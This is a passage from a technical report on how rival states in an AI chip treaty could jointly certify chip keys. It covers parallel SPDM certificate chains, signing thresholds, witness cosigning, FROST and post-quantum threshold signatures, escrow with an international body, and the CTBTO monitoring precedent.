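The states could co-sign in two ways. In the first, each chip has a single certificate with several signatures. The factory sends every state the same document, which contains the chip's public key, model and serial number. Each state makes whatever checks it can and signs the document with its own key. The factory attaches all the signatures, and a checker that holds every state's public key tests each one. However, X.509, the usual certificate format, has a place for only one issuer's signature. The others would have to go in an added field or a separate file, and the parties would need to write new checking software.

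Each chip could instead have several ordinary certificates, each leading to a different national root. China would issue one certificate for the chip's key, the United States would issue another, and each would check reports against its own chain. Existing software can handle this, and the states need not coordinate their signing. A government that stopped trusting some chips could revoke its own certificates for them without affecting any other state's.

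An existing standard already lets a device hold such parallel chains. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines how one component verifies another's identity, and ISO/IEC published it as an international standard, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF, the industry body that wrote the protocol, explains in its *SPDM Architecture White Paper* that a device can have up to eight certificate slots, each storing a complete chain that may have its own root. The manufacturer fills slot 0 during production, and other parties can use the remaining seven.

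Seven states could therefore store their chains on one chip beside the manufacturer's. A larger treaty could still work, because a state can keep copies of the certificates it issues and does not need the chip to supply them. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), version 1.4 adds "banks" of up to eight slots, with each bank for a different signing algorithm, and support for signatures designed to resist quantum computers. States could install new chains in a second bank before they retired the old ones.

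A checker can combine the chains only if they all certify the same key. Early versions of SPDM guaranteed this by requiring all slots to share one key pair, but DMTF's *SPDM Specification* now lets a device use several. A dishonest host could show an American certificate for a key in one device and a Chinese certificate for a key in another, as though both states had approved the same chip. To detect this, the checker would have to compare the public keys as well as test the signatures.

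### Installing a state's certificate

CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* sets out how an owner can add a chain to a device that uses Caliptra, an open design for the security block inside a chip. It reserves slot 0 for the vendor, slot 2 for the owner and slot 3 for a tenant who rents the machine, and it needs SPDM 1.3 or later. NVIDIA's current security controllers do not accept outside certificates, but a treaty could require future chips to support a similar procedure, with a state in the owner's place:

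1. The state challenges the chip, which proves its identity with the manufacturer's chain in slot 0.
2. The state sends a random number and asks for the public key that it intends to certify. The chip returns the key and the number in a message signed with another of its keys.
3. The state checks this message and issues a certificate under its own root.
4. The state sends the certificate to the chip, which stores it only if the sender has the credential for that slot. Without this control, an attacker could install false certificates, lock out the rightful signer or wear out the memory by rewriting it.
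5. The state reads the certificate back and asks the chip for a new attestation that uses it.

The procedure begins by checking the manufacturer's certificate chain, so the state's certificate is only as reliable as that chain is on that day. The Open Compute Project's draft acknowledges this dependence but notes that it ends once the owner has issued its certificate. If China certified an NVIDIA chip on Monday and someone stole NVIDIA's root key on Tuesday, China could go on trusting that chip. But any false keys that NVIDIA had already certified would pass the initial check, and China would sign them too. The draft allows an owner to use other evidence that a device is authentic. For a suspicious state, that would mean having an inspector physically present with the chip.

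Caliptra also offers a partial defence against copied keys, which a transparency log cannot detect. The chip receives one secret at the factory and can receive a second random value after delivery, and it derives one of its identity keys from both. The Open Compute Project suggests that owners certify this key if they fear that somebody extracted the factory secret before delivery. In a treaty, the government that does not control the chipmaker could supply the second value. Even if the chipmaker had kept the factory secret, neither it nor the government could work out the key alone. This comes closer than a pair of signatures to Simmons's rule that each party should need to trust only what it contributed. The defence would fail if the chipmaker had built in a way to read the second value, or if the host extracted both secrets from the chip.

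### Which signatures to require

Once several states have signed a chip's certificate, each checker needs a rule for how many signatures are enough and which states they must come from. The rule could require all the signatures, the one from the checker's own state, or any *k* of them.

Suppose five states sign certificates: the host, two of its allies, the monitor and a neutral state. The host's chipmaker creates a key on a server and claims it belongs to a chip. The host and its allies sign the certificate. The monitor and the neutral state refuse, because their observers never saw the chip. The monitor rejects the forgery if it requires all five signatures or its own, but accepts it if any three signatures are enough.

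If the two allies are instead the monitor's, they and the monitor could certify a false key and frame the host. The table compares both cases.

| Rule | Forgery signed by the host and two allies | Forgery signed by the monitor and two allies | Refusals that block a genuine chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must sign | Every checker rejects it | Every checker rejects it | One |
| The checker's own state must sign | The monitor and the neutral state reject it | The host and the neutral state reject it | One, but only for that state's checker |
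| Any three must sign | The monitor accepts it | The neutral state accepts it | Three |

To guard against false proof of compliance, a monitor needs only its own signature on a chip's certificate. The host needs to sign too, to guard against false accusations. If an arbiter ignores any accusation based on a chip the host did not certify, the monitor cannot frame the host with an invented chip. The host also cannot deny knowing about a chip whose certificate it signed. A sensible minimum is therefore for both the host and the monitor to sign, whatever other states do. Either could then delay a genuine chip by refusing to sign, so the treaty would need a procedure for handling refusals. It would also have to treat an unsigned chip as a breach. Otherwise, a host could leave its secret chips uncertified and escape any accusation based on their reports.

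Accepting any *k* signatures prevents one state from blocking a chip, but several states might cheat together. If the largest such group has *b* states, *k* must be at least *b* + 1 to stop the group from forging certificates. To stop it from blocking genuine chips, the other states must be able to supply *k* signatures without it, so there must be at least 2*b* + 1 signers in total. Two rivals acting alone would need a third signer. If each had two allies who would cheat on its behalf, the treaty would need seven signers and a threshold of four. The seventh signer would have to be independent of both camps, because if it gave in to pressure from one side, that side could forge certificates.

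Even then, a host might get one serial number certified for two different keys by showing each key to a different group of signers. Two groups of four out of seven states may share only one member, which could be the host itself. To rule this out when up to *f* signers are dishonest, there must be at least 3*f* + 1 signers, of whom 2*f* + 1 must sign. With three dishonest states, that means ten signers and a threshold of seven. Any two groups of seven would then share at least four states, including an honest one that would notice the repeated serial number. A log that all the signers check before signing would also reveal the repeated serial number, and would require fewer states.

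### Thousands of witnesses

The signers need not all be states. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) propose in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that an authority send every statement to a large and varied group of witnesses, who sign it before anyone else will accept it. Someone who stole the authority's key could then not use it in secret unless they also controlled enough witnesses, because they would have to show the forgery to honest ones. For chips, the witnesses could include universities, standards bodies and competing chipmakers.

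Attaching each signature separately is practical for tens of witnesses, or perhaps a few hundred. For larger groups, Syta and colleagues designed a protocol called CoSi, which combines all the signatures into one. It uses a number *G* in a system of arithmetic where anyone can compute *G*ˣ from *x*, but nobody can feasibly recover *x* from *G*ˣ. Each witness *i* has a private key *xᵢ* and a public key *Xᵢ* = *G*^*xᵢ*. To sign a certificate *S*, the witnesses and the authority take these steps:

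1. Each witness picks a secret random number *vᵢ* and sends *Vᵢ* = *G*^*vᵢ* to the authority.
2. The authority multiplies these values together to get *V*, hashes *V* with the certificate to get *c* = H(*V*, *S*), and sends *c* to the witnesses.
3. Each witness replies with *rᵢ* = *vᵢ* − *c*·*xᵢ*.
4. The authority adds the replies to get *r*. The pair (*c*, *r*) is the joint signature.

A checker multiplies the witnesses' public keys to get *X* and computes *G*ʳ·*X*ᶜ. If all the witnesses took part, the private keys cancel out and the result is *V*, so hashing it with the certificate gives *c* again. If some witnesses were offline, the signature lists them and the checker leaves out their keys. The checker can therefore see who signed and apply any rule, such as requiring signatures from its own state and from at least one witness on each continent.

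Every witness must first prove that it knows the private key matching its public key. Otherwise a state could wait for its rival to publish a key *X*, then publish *G*ʸ·*X*⁻¹ as its own. The product of the two keys would be *G*ʸ, so the dishonest state, which knows *y*, could sign for both.

In tests with 8,000 witnesses and simulated network delays of 200 milliseconds, CoSi produced a signature in about two seconds. The signature was less than 100 bytes when nearly all the witnesses signed. Cryptographers later showed that an attacker who opens many signing sessions at once can forge signatures in this version of the protocol, so a treaty would need one of its successors.

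A treaty among states would hardly need to compress the signatures. If 190 countries each added a 64-byte signature, a chip's certificate would grow by about 12 kilobytes. Governments could also sign one hash covering a factory's entire daily output, since witness co-signing suits work done in batches. Using thousands of witnesses is meant to make it hard for a forger to bribe or coerce enough of them, but very few would ever see a chip.

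### What a co-signer has seen

The main objection to co-signing is that a signature adds no assurance if the signer has no evidence of its own for what it certifies. Syta and colleagues concede the same limit for websites, where only the issuing authority may have the information to tell whether a key belongs to a name. If all the signers copy the chipmaker's list, five signatures give no more assurance than the chipmaker's alone.

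Multiple signatures could do harm, because people check less carefully when they expect others to check. Anderson points out that if each of five people misses an error one time in ten, all five ought to miss it only once in 100,000. Yet in 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours despite having about five checks. Handlers worked from an out-of-date schedule, and ground crew did not look through the glass panels that would have shown live warheads. Nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers, and the navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles. Governments could fail in the same way if each assumed another had sent an inspector, and a rule that accepts any *k* signatures would hide the failure.

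The reply is that a co-signature should record what the signer's own observers witnessed. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses who run out of time to check a statement could give one signature meaning they have seen it and withhold a second meaning they have validated it. For chips, a "seen" signature could mean that the entry is public, its key and serial number are new, and the total does not exceed the factory's declared output. A government can check all of this remotely. A "validated" signature would mean that the government's observer watched a particular chip answer a challenge with that key.

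A monitor could then require a validated signature from its own state and treat the others as supporting evidence. This would be expensive, since its observers would have to be present wherever factories provision chips. If they watched only a sample, the monitor should give the remaining chips a "seen" signature and decide openly how much to rely on them.

Chips already in data centres were made before foreign observers could watch. An inspector could still visit, challenge a chip and certify its key. The inspector would have to be sure that the answer came from the chip being tested and not from a server elsewhere. The visit also would not reveal whether someone had copied the key years earlier.

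## Splitting one root key among states

States could share one root key, divided so that nobody can use it alone, instead of co-signing with separate keys. With a threshold signature, a quorum's computers would together produce one ordinary signature that anyone could check with one public key, and no machine would need to hold the whole key. Some internet bodies already require several people to act before anyone can use an important root key, but one machine still holds the whole key.

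### Dividing a number into shares

The method builds on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Shamir's scheme uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose a dealer wants any two of three states to be able to recover the number 42. The dealer picks a random slope, say 17, and forms the line *f*(*x*) = 42 + 17*x*. State 1 receives *f*(1) = 59, State 2 receives *f*(2) = 76 and State 3 receives *f*(3) = 93. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, so only the remainder after dividing by 97 is kept.

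States 1 and 3 can find the secret, *f*(0), by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results. With two participants, a state's weight is the other state's number divided by the other's number minus its own. State 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2, and State 3's is 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 97 is the same as multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98 leaves a remainder of 1. The weights are therefore 50 and 48:

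50 × 59 + 48 × 93 = 7,414 = 76 × 97 + **42**

One share reveals nothing about the secret. State 1 knows that the line passes through 59 at *x* = 1, but for every possible secret from 0 to 96, exactly one slope fits. For a larger threshold *t*, the dealer adds terms in *x*², *x*³ and so on up to *x*^(*t*−1), so that it takes *t* points to determine the curve.

Splitting a key into shares protects it in storage. But to sign a certificate, the states would have to combine their shares on one machine, and whoever controlled that machine could copy the key and sign alone from then on.

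Some signature methods make this unnecessary, including the Schnorr signature, which CoSi builds on. The signer's reply is *r* + *c*·*s*, where *r* is a secret random number, *c* is the challenge (a hash of the message and *G*ʳ, with *G* as in CoSi) and *s* is the private key. Since *s* is a weighted sum of the shares, each state can compute its own part of the reply and let somebody else add the parts up.

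Suppose the challenge is 5, State 1's random number is 10 and State 3's is 20. State 1 replies with 10 + 5 × 50 × 59, which is 16 modulo 97. State 3 replies with 20 + 5 × 48 × 93, which is 30. The total is 46. A single signer with the whole key, 42, and the random number 30 would have given the same reply, because 30 + 5 × 42 = 240, which is 46 modulo 97. Nobody had to compute the whole key, and the random numbers hide the shares. But if State 1 used the number 10 again with a different challenge, anyone could subtract one reply from the other and work out its share.

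### Making a key that nobody has seen

A dealer who splits a root key among states must first hold the whole key. *RFC 9591* describes using a dealer as one way to set up FROST, a threshold version of Schnorr signatures, and warns that participants must trust the dealer to delete the key afterwards. Rival states could not confirm the deletion, just as they cannot confirm that a chipmaker has destroyed its copies of a chip's key.

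The alternative is distributed key generation, in which each state acts as dealer for its own secret. The root key is the sum of these secrets. In the table, three states use this method and get the same shares as before.

| Dealer | Its secret line | Sent to State 1 | Sent to State 2 | Sent to State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 10 + 5*x* | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| State 2 | 20 + 4*x* | 24 | 28 | 32 |
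| State 3 | 12 + 8*x* | 20 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 42 + 17*x* | 59 | 76 | 93 |

Each state adds up the numbers it receives and keeps the total as its share. The key is 42, but no state can calculate it without another's help. If at least one state in a larger group chooses its secret at random and keeps it to itself, the others cannot predict the key.

A dishonest state might send numbers that do not lie on one line, and some quorums would then fail to produce valid signatures. A method published by the cryptographer Paul Feldman in 1987 prevents this. A state with the line *a* + *bx* publishes *A* = *G*ᵃ and *B* = *G*ᵇ, which do not reveal *a* or *b*. When state number *i* receives the value *v*, it checks that *G*ᵛ equals *A*·*B*ⁱ. Each state should also prove that it knows its secret, for the same reason that CoSi's witnesses do. The root's public key is the product of all the published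 *A* values.

States can later replace their shares without changing the key. They jointly generate a line whose value at zero is 0, such as 30*x*, and add it to the old one. The shares become 89, 39 and 86, and the secret is still 42. A spy who stole State 1's old share and later State 3's new one would get 94 from combining them, instead of 42. The same technique can give shares to new members or change the threshold. These changes protect the key only if enough members delete their old shares, because a quorum of old shares can still recover it.

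### The two rounds of FROST

FROST needs a coordinator to pass messages around, but the coordinator holds no secrets. The chip factory could do the job, or the states could send their messages directly to one another. To sign a certificate *S* under the root public key *P*, the first round consists of step 1 and the second of steps 2 to 4:

1. Each participating state *i* picks two secret random numbers, *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*, and sends *Dᵢ* = *G*^*dᵢ* and *Eᵢ* = *G*^*eᵢ* to the coordinator.
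2. The coordinator sends every participant the certificate and the full list of these values.
3. Each state computes a binding factor *ρᵢ* for every participant by hashing *P*, *S*, the list and the participant's number. It multiplies all the terms *Dᵢ*·*Eᵢ*^*ρᵢ* to get *R*, and hashes *R*, *P* and *S* to get the challenge *c*.
4. Each state sends back its partial signature, *zᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *ρᵢeᵢ* + *λᵢsᵢc*, where *sᵢ* is its share of the key and *λᵢ* is its weight, such as 50 or 48 in the example.
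5. The coordinator adds the partial signatures: *z* = *z*₁ + *z*₂ + … over all the participants. The finished signature is the pair (*R*, *z*).

A checker confirms that *G*ᶻ = *R*·*P*ᶜ, as it would for a single signer. One version of FROST produces signatures that work with existing checkers for Ed25519, a common signature standard. Signing for checkers that accept only ECDSA, another common method, would require a different threshold protocol.

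The binding factor ties each partial signature to one certificate and one list of participants. It stops an attacker from mixing replies from many simultaneous sessions, which is how cryptographers broke the original CoSi. According to Connolly and colleagues, a coordinator working with *t* − 1 dishonest participants cannot forge a signature.

Disrupting FROST is much easier than forging a signature with it. One state can spoil a signature by sending a wrong number in step 4. The coordinator can identify that state by checking each partial signature against the sender's public value *G*^*sᵢ*, then restart with a different state in its place. A state that does not answer also stops the session, but an add-on protocol called ROAST lets the others finish if enough of them remain.

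Each state could write its own software from the public specification and run it on its own machine. A separate machine matters because FROST requires fresh random numbers, and a machine supplied by a rival could use them to leak secrets. The same risk arose with the Carter-era missile sensors. FROST can't safely use Anderson's remedy, a signature with no random choice, because *RFC 9591* warns that deriving the numbers by a fixed rule can expose the whole key.

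### What the quorum would have to sign

Sharing only NVIDIA's root key among states would achieve little, because NVIDIA would still hold the factory authorities' keys and could use them to certify 5,000 keys on a server. To prevent this, the quorum would have to sign either each chip's certificate or one hash for each day's output. With a daily hash, each chip would need extra data linking its certificate to the hash, which existing checkers are not built to handle.

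The states would also need evidence that each key was in a real chip. Connolly and colleagues recommend that participants validate what they sign instead of signing any message sent to them. States that sign separately can each mark their signature as "seen" or "validated", but a joint signature cannot show that two states sent observers to the factory while three only read a list. The treaty could require every participant to have had an observer present, or use two shared keys with different meanings.

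### Votes and vetoes

Forging and blocking work as they do under co-signing when any *k* signatures are enough. With *n* shares and a threshold of *t*, forging takes *t* shares and blocking takes *n* − *t* + 1 refusals. Losing *n* − *t* + 1 shares that have no backups would destroy the key. Raising *t* therefore makes it harder to forge a signature but easier to block one or to lose the key by accident.

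No rule can both prevent each of two rival blocs from blocking a certificate and protect each from being outvoted. Suppose each bloc has *b* shares and neutral states have *m*, so that *n* = 2*b* + *m*, and signing requires *t* shares. If a bloc cannot block a certificate alone, then *t* is at most *n* − *b* = *b* + *m*. The other bloc and the neutral states together hold *b* + *m* shares, so they can sign over the first bloc's objection.

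More complex sharing rules, such as giving one state several shares or making another's participation compulsory, don't avoid the problem. Under any rule, if a bloc cannot block a signature, everyone else can sign without it.

| Shares (bloc + bloc + neutrals) | Threshold | Extra shares one bloc needs to forge | Refusals that block | Can one bloc block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 0 | 2 of 2 | 1, from its rival | 1 | Yes |
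| 1 + 1 + 1 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 3 + 3 + 1 | 3 of 7 | 0 | 5 | No |
| 3 + 3 + 1 | 4 of 7 | 1 | 4 | No |
| 3 + 3 + 1 | 5 of 7 | 2, at least one from its rival | 3 | Yes |
| 2 + 2 + 3 | 5 of 7 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 2 + 2 + 5 | 7 of 9 | 5 | 3 | No |

The effect of a five-of-seven threshold depends on which states hold the seven shares. If there are two blocs of three states and one neutral state, each bloc has a veto. If there are two blocs of two and three neutrals, neither bloc has a veto, but a bloc that wins over all three neutrals can certify anything without the other bloc's agreement.

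If the parties reject vetoes, their safest threshold is *b* + *m*, the highest at which neither bloc can obstruct alone. A bloc then needs help from every neutral state to forge. Getting that help would be difficult with five neutrals, provided that both rivals really accept all five as neutral. However, a bloc needs help from only one neutral to obstruct.

There is a strong case for giving the United States and China each a veto, because a false certificate could hide a secret training run, while a refusal is at least visible. Both could have a veto without excluding other states if the key were the sum of three numbers. Each rival would hold one number, and five neutral states would share the third so that any three of them could use it. Every certificate would then need the approval of both rivals and three neutrals. But each rival could also stop the other from certifying new chips, which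 risks deadlock.

### One joint signature or several separate ones

A joint signature is shorter than several separate ones, but this matters little while each signature is only 64 bytes. The saving is larger with ML-DSA, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers, whose smallest version has signatures of about 2.4 kilobytes. Seven of these would take up 17 kilobytes, which could be awkward if each chip had to store them.

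A more important advantage is that the public key stays the same when the membership changes. With co-signing, every checker needs an updated list of keys whenever a state joins, leaves or replaces a stolen key. With a shared key, the members can redistribute the shares without updating the checkers. This would be especially useful for signatures that the chip itself checks, such as those on its firmware, because a chip may hold the public key for that check in circuitry that nobody can rewrite. If the treaty members generated the firmware-signing key together before production, later changes of membership would not affect the chip.

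Under co-signing, however, a monitor can insist on its own signature. With a shared root, it gets the same protection only if it has a veto, and then its refusal blocks the certificate for everyone. Co-signing also lets cautious and trusting states use different rules for the same chip, which a shared root does not allow.

Theft is also harder to notice with a split key. If a spy steals enough shares, the forged signature looks like any other and does not show whose shares were used, whereas a certificate forged with a co-signer's stolen key carries a signature that the co-signer knows it never made. A transparency log of certificates would still help, because members could look for entries they had not approved.

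### Finding out who signed

If a false certificate turned up, the treaty's members would want to know who had signed it. Boneh and Komlo distinguish private threshold signatures, which hide the signers, from accountable ones, which identify all of them. An accountable scheme also prevents one quorum from framing another. FROST's signatures are private, so members could not tell from the signature which states had signed unless every state was required to sign, as in a two-state treaty with a threshold of two.

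Keeping the partial signatures from each session would not solve this, because a guilty quorum could falsify them. In the example with the secret 42, States 1 and 3 know two points on the line, so they can calculate State 2's share, *f*(2) = 76, and produce partial signatures in its name. In general, any *t* members who pool their shares can calculate everyone else's.

The way shares are divided can sometimes narrow down the suspects in a forgery. If two rival blocs hold three shares each, a neutral state holds one, and signing requires four, a forgery that helps one bloc must have used the neutral state's share or one from the rival bloc. Investigators still could not tell whether the holder had cooperated or a spy had stolen the share.

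The simplest accountable method is co-signing, in which each member signs separately. Boneh and Komlo also designed a hybrid called TAPS, whose signatures hide the signers from the public but let a tracer with a secret key identify them. A neutral state might prefer this to a public record, since a superpower could punish it for signing over its objection. But the secrecy would protect that state only if the threshold could be met without every neutral state, and at a threshold of *b* + *m*, all of them must have signed.

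The states would then need a tracer they all trusted, and choosing one would be much like choosing a root signer. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) criticises TAPS for its centralised design and proposes a decentralised version. Either scheme would need new software to check signatures, so the states would lose one of the main conveniences of a shared key. For a treaty with only a few signers who are willing to be named, co-signing is a much simpler way to provide accountability.

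### Threshold signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break FROST, and a treaty's root may have to last for decades. The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024. Like a FROST signer, an ML-DSA signer replies with a random number plus the challenge times the key, but the numbers have to stay small. Some replies would leak information about the key, so the signer discards them and tries again. A single signer can do this in private, but a group has to decide whether to discard a reply without revealing it to its members, some of whom may be dishonest.

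In *Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, Celi, del Pino and colleagues solve this for up to six parties by having each one test its own part of the reply before revealing it. To keep the shares small, they also replace Shamir's curves with many small numbers that add up to the key, and give each number to several parties. For a threshold of four out of six, there are 20 numbers, one for each possible group of three parties. Any four parties have all 20 between them, because each number goes to three parties and only two are missing. Any three parties lack the number that went only to the other three.

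The protocol produces an ordinary ML-DSA signature. The researchers measured the delay by running the protocol between a laptop in Taipei and rented servers in Seoul, London and Virginia.

| Threshold | Data per party, per attempt | Time per attempt between continents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 21 kB | 0.62 s (Taipei, Virginia) |
| 4 of 6 | 388 kB | 0.75 s (Taipei, Virginia, London) |
| 6 of 6 | 194 kB | 0.66 s (all four locations) |

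These figures are for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Each signing attempt succeeds about half the time, so a signature takes two attempts on average. Four of six states could sign 100,000 chip certificates one after another in about 42 hours, with each state handling about 78 gigabytes of data, which is easily manageable for a government.

Signing requires much more communication with more than six parties. Celi and colleagues estimate that a signing attempt could require up to 6 megabytes per party with seven parties and 70 megabytes with eight. Six megabytes would be too much for a busy website but not for seven governments signing one hash a day. The protocol stays secure as long as the number of dishonest parties is below the threshold, even if they are a majority, and it includes distributed key generation. It can also split an existing ML-DSA key, at an estimated loss of 7 to 12 bits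 of security, but a chipmaker that handed over its key this way might keep a copy. Celi and colleagues describe their code as a prototype that needs further security review before anyone relies on it.

Kao and Chang (2026), in *TALUS*, offer a protocol for any number of parties. They found that the hardest of the joint tests is unnecessary for about 32% of random numbers at one of ML-DSA's security levels. The parties can pick out these numbers before they know what they will sign, and then need only two rounds to produce a signature. Quorus, a rival scheme, needs 16 to 29 rounds. Kao and Chang measured a few milliseconds of computation per signature on one machine but did not test the protocol over a network.

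This speed reduces security somewhat, because each signature leaks a little information about the key. Kao and Chang therefore require a new key after about 2¹⁴ (16,384) signatures. Signing 100,000 chips individually would take seven keys, while a key that signed one hash a day would last almost 45 years.

A bigger difficulty for a treaty is that the two-round version assumes an honest majority and needs at least 2*t* − 1 parties, so it can't give both rival blocs a veto. For each bloc to have a veto, *t* must be at least *b* + *m* + 1. The protocol would then need at least 2*b* + 2*m* + 1 parties, but there are only 2*b* + *m*. Even with a threshold of four out of seven, all seven parties must help to prepare the random numbers. Kao and Chang also have a one-round version, but it depends on a trusted hardware enclave, and states that doubt one another's chips are unlikely to want to rely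 on one.

Another option relies only on hash functions instead of ML-DSA's mathematics. In the standard methods LMS and XMSS, a key is a large collection of one-time keys, and anyone who sees the same one used twice can forge signatures. *Haystack* (Kelsey, Lucks and Lang, 2026) divides the one-time keys among all the groups entitled to sign, and every member of a group must take part to use one of its keys. A threshold of four out of seven gives 35 groups, so 2²⁰ one-time keys would allow each group nearly 30,000 signatures. With ten out of twenty, there would be 184,756 groups, and each could sign only five times.

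Haystack suits a treaty because the states could choose exactly which groups may sign, for example only those that include both the United States and China. Each signature also identifies the one-time key used to make it, so anyone with a list of which group owns which keys could tell which group had signed. This needs no new signature format, because Haystack produces ordinary LMS or XMSS signatures.

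Haystack, however, needs a trusted dealer, who creates all the keys along with 0.1 to 10 gigabytes of public data. A dishonest dealer could forge any group's signature and so frame its members. In *Dealing Haystack*, Muñoz, Agudo and colleagues (2026) tested the scheme under realistic network conditions and found that it performed comparably to other post-quantum threshold schemes. They also tried to reduce the dealer's power. Their lighter version stops the dealer from impersonating members during signing, but the dealer can still forge signatures. Rival states would need the heavier version, which has no dealer because the members run the whole setup as a joint computation.

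States willing to use new software to check signatures would have more options. Threshold versions of Raccoon, another quantum-resistant method, support up to 1,024 parties but have signatures of 12 to 13 kilobytes, according to Celi and colleagues. *Threshold Signatures in the Head* (2026) presents a design that can be based on the widely used cipher AES and adds as little as 200 bytes per signer.

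NIST is collecting such schemes but has not standardised any of them. It issued a call for submissions in January 2026, and by mid-October 60 proposals had gone through its preview stage, according to NIST's project page. They include FROST, Haystack, TALUS, Quorus and the scheme from Celi's team, which the team entered as Mithril. The Mithril and TALUS teams both report patents or pending patents that may apply.

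The next stage requires full specifications and open-source code, but NIST had not confirmed the deadlines when the previews ended. NIST plans to report on the submissions after a period of public analysis, and the report may recommend further processes (Brandao and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). Negotiators who wanted a standardised way to share an ML-DSA root would therefore have to wait for one of those processes.

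## Giving the root key to an international body

States that cannot agree on how to share a root key could give it to an international body. One trained team of inspectors could cover the chip factories, so thirty governments would not each have to send observers. The body could keep serial numbers confidential and tell each rival only whether the other's totals matched its declaration. In a dispute, other governments might trust a third party's records more than either side's. How much the body could abuse its position depends on which role the treaty gives it.

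### Four possible roles

The body could sign every chip's certificate itself. It could hold a chipmaker's root key in escrow, to be used or released only on agreed conditions. It could hold one share of a key that the rivals have split. Or it could run a directory that publishes each country's root certificate, and leave the countries to certify chips themselves.

| Role | What the body could do wrong | What would limit it |
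|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certify keys that are in no chip, refuse genuine chips, or revoke valid certificates | Outside evidence, such as a public log or the rivals' own inspectors |
| Escrow agent | Use the key too early, refuse to release it, lose it, or let someone copy it | A log in which the chipmaker could spot signatures it had not requested |
| Holder of one share, when any two of three can sign | Join either rival in certifying false keys | It needs a partner for every signature |
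| Directory | Leave out a country's root, publish a false one, or send different lists to different countries | Each country knows its own root, and countries can compare lists |

If the international body issued the certificates, it would have all the power over them that NVIDIA has now. Like a co-signing state, it would need its own inspectors at the factory to avoid relying on the chipmaker's list of keys.

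The body could instead hold only one share of the root key. Suppose the United States and China hold one share each, and any two of the three holders can sign. The two countries could sign without the body whenever they agreed, so it would decide only the cases where they disagreed. Both would put the most pressure on it in the cases that mattered most to them. The treaty could require all three shares, but the body could then halt certification by itself.

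### Holding a chipmaker's key in escrow

In the mildest form of escrow, NVIDIA would go on signing certificates and the body would keep a backup copy of the root key. The body would use its copy only if, for example, the US government ordered the company to stop certifying chips in China. This would protect a host from being refused certificates. It would not prevent forgery, because the company could still sign any certificate. It would also make forgeries harder to trace, since either holder of the key could have signed a false certificate.

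Under a stricter version, the company would hand over its only copy of the root key and ask the body for each signature. The body could then compare every request with the chips its inspectors had counted, but other states could not confirm that the company had kept no copy. The body could remove this doubt by generating a new root key that the company never held, but it would then effectively be an issuer. In either case, the body would also have to take over the signing done by the factory authorities.

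Somebody must also decide when the conditions for releasing the key are met. If both rivals have to consent, the one accused of withholding certificates can block the release. If the international body decides alone, releasing the key amounts to a ruling against one side, which the body may hesitate to make.

### A directory of national roots

Countries already use a shared directory to help verify each other's electronic passports. The chip in each passport stores the holder's details and a signature over them. Each country has its own root key, which certifies the keys that sign its passports, and a border officer abroad needs that country's root certificate to verify the signature. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal, runs the Public Key Directory, through which countries exchange certificates and lists of revoked ones. It also publishes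 a signed list of national root certificates. ICAO does not sign passports, and each country decides which roots to accept.

ICAO would have trouble doing lasting damage by publishing false root certificates in its directory. If it replaced France's root with a false one, genuine French passports would start to fail checks abroad, and France could detect the switch by comparing the published certificate with its own. Countries can also exchange roots directly through their diplomats.

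This works because the border officer mainly wants to know whether France issued the passport. If the French government put a false name in a genuine passport, perhaps for a spy, every signature would be valid and the directory would not help. A treaty on AI chips has to deal with that kind of lie. A host that wanted to certify 5,000 keys on a server would certify them under its own genuine root. A directory would be a convenient way to distribute co-signing states' keys, but it would not protect a monitor from false proof of compliance.

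### Certificates for states that distrusted one another

The closest precedent for an international issuer comes from environmental monitoring. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties* describes a project that began in early 1999. An international organisation wanted to authenticate data from monitoring stations around the world, which could provide evidence that one country was producing contaminants harmful to its neighbours. Each member state wanted to judge for itself whether the data were genuine and what they proved, and refused to let the organisation speak for it. The designers therefore decided that no single person should be in charge of any part of the system on which trust in the data depended.

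Crawford and Chadwick do not name the organisation, but their description matches the one set up to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (the CTBTO), whose sensors detect vibrations in the ground and sound in the oceans, and sample the air. According to S&P Global's staff profile *Scott Crawford*, Crawford was the first information security officer at the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna. Craft had proposed a public-key system with distributed trust for the same treaty in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*.

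The designers first looked at threshold cryptography. They studied banks, which exchange valuable messages with competitors they don't fully trust. Eight American and European institutions had just founded a company called Identrus to certify parties in electronic transactions, and one of its early participants, CertCo, had built a threshold system. Having several parties jointly sign every reading at a remote station would have been too complicated. The designers considered using a threshold signature only for the authority that would certify the stations' keys, but rejected that too, for two reasons.

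The first reason was security. In a 1996 paper, Langford had found weaknesses in the threshold systems of the time. In one attack, a few colluding members could forge the group's signature, which in effect reduced the threshold to two, whatever its official value. In another, a dishonest member could influence how the key was created and learn the whole key. Langford concluded that systems that generated the key without a trusted centre were more complicated and therefore easier to manipulate.

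The second reason was a dispute about algorithms. Several member states wanted the stations to use DSS, the US government's signature standard, because its keys could only sign, while keys for RSA, the main alternative, could also encrypt messages. Many governments were then worried about the export of encryption and did not want an organisation that represented them to spread it around the world. But nobody had yet published a practical threshold version of DSS. The designers briefly considered certifying DSS keys with a threshold system based on another algorithm, but expected that mixing algorithms would cause other problems.

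The first reason is much weaker now that protocols such as FROST exist. The second could easily return in another form, because China has its own national signature standard, SM2, and might prefer it to an American one. Negotiators would then have to find a threshold protocol for whichever algorithm both sides accepted.

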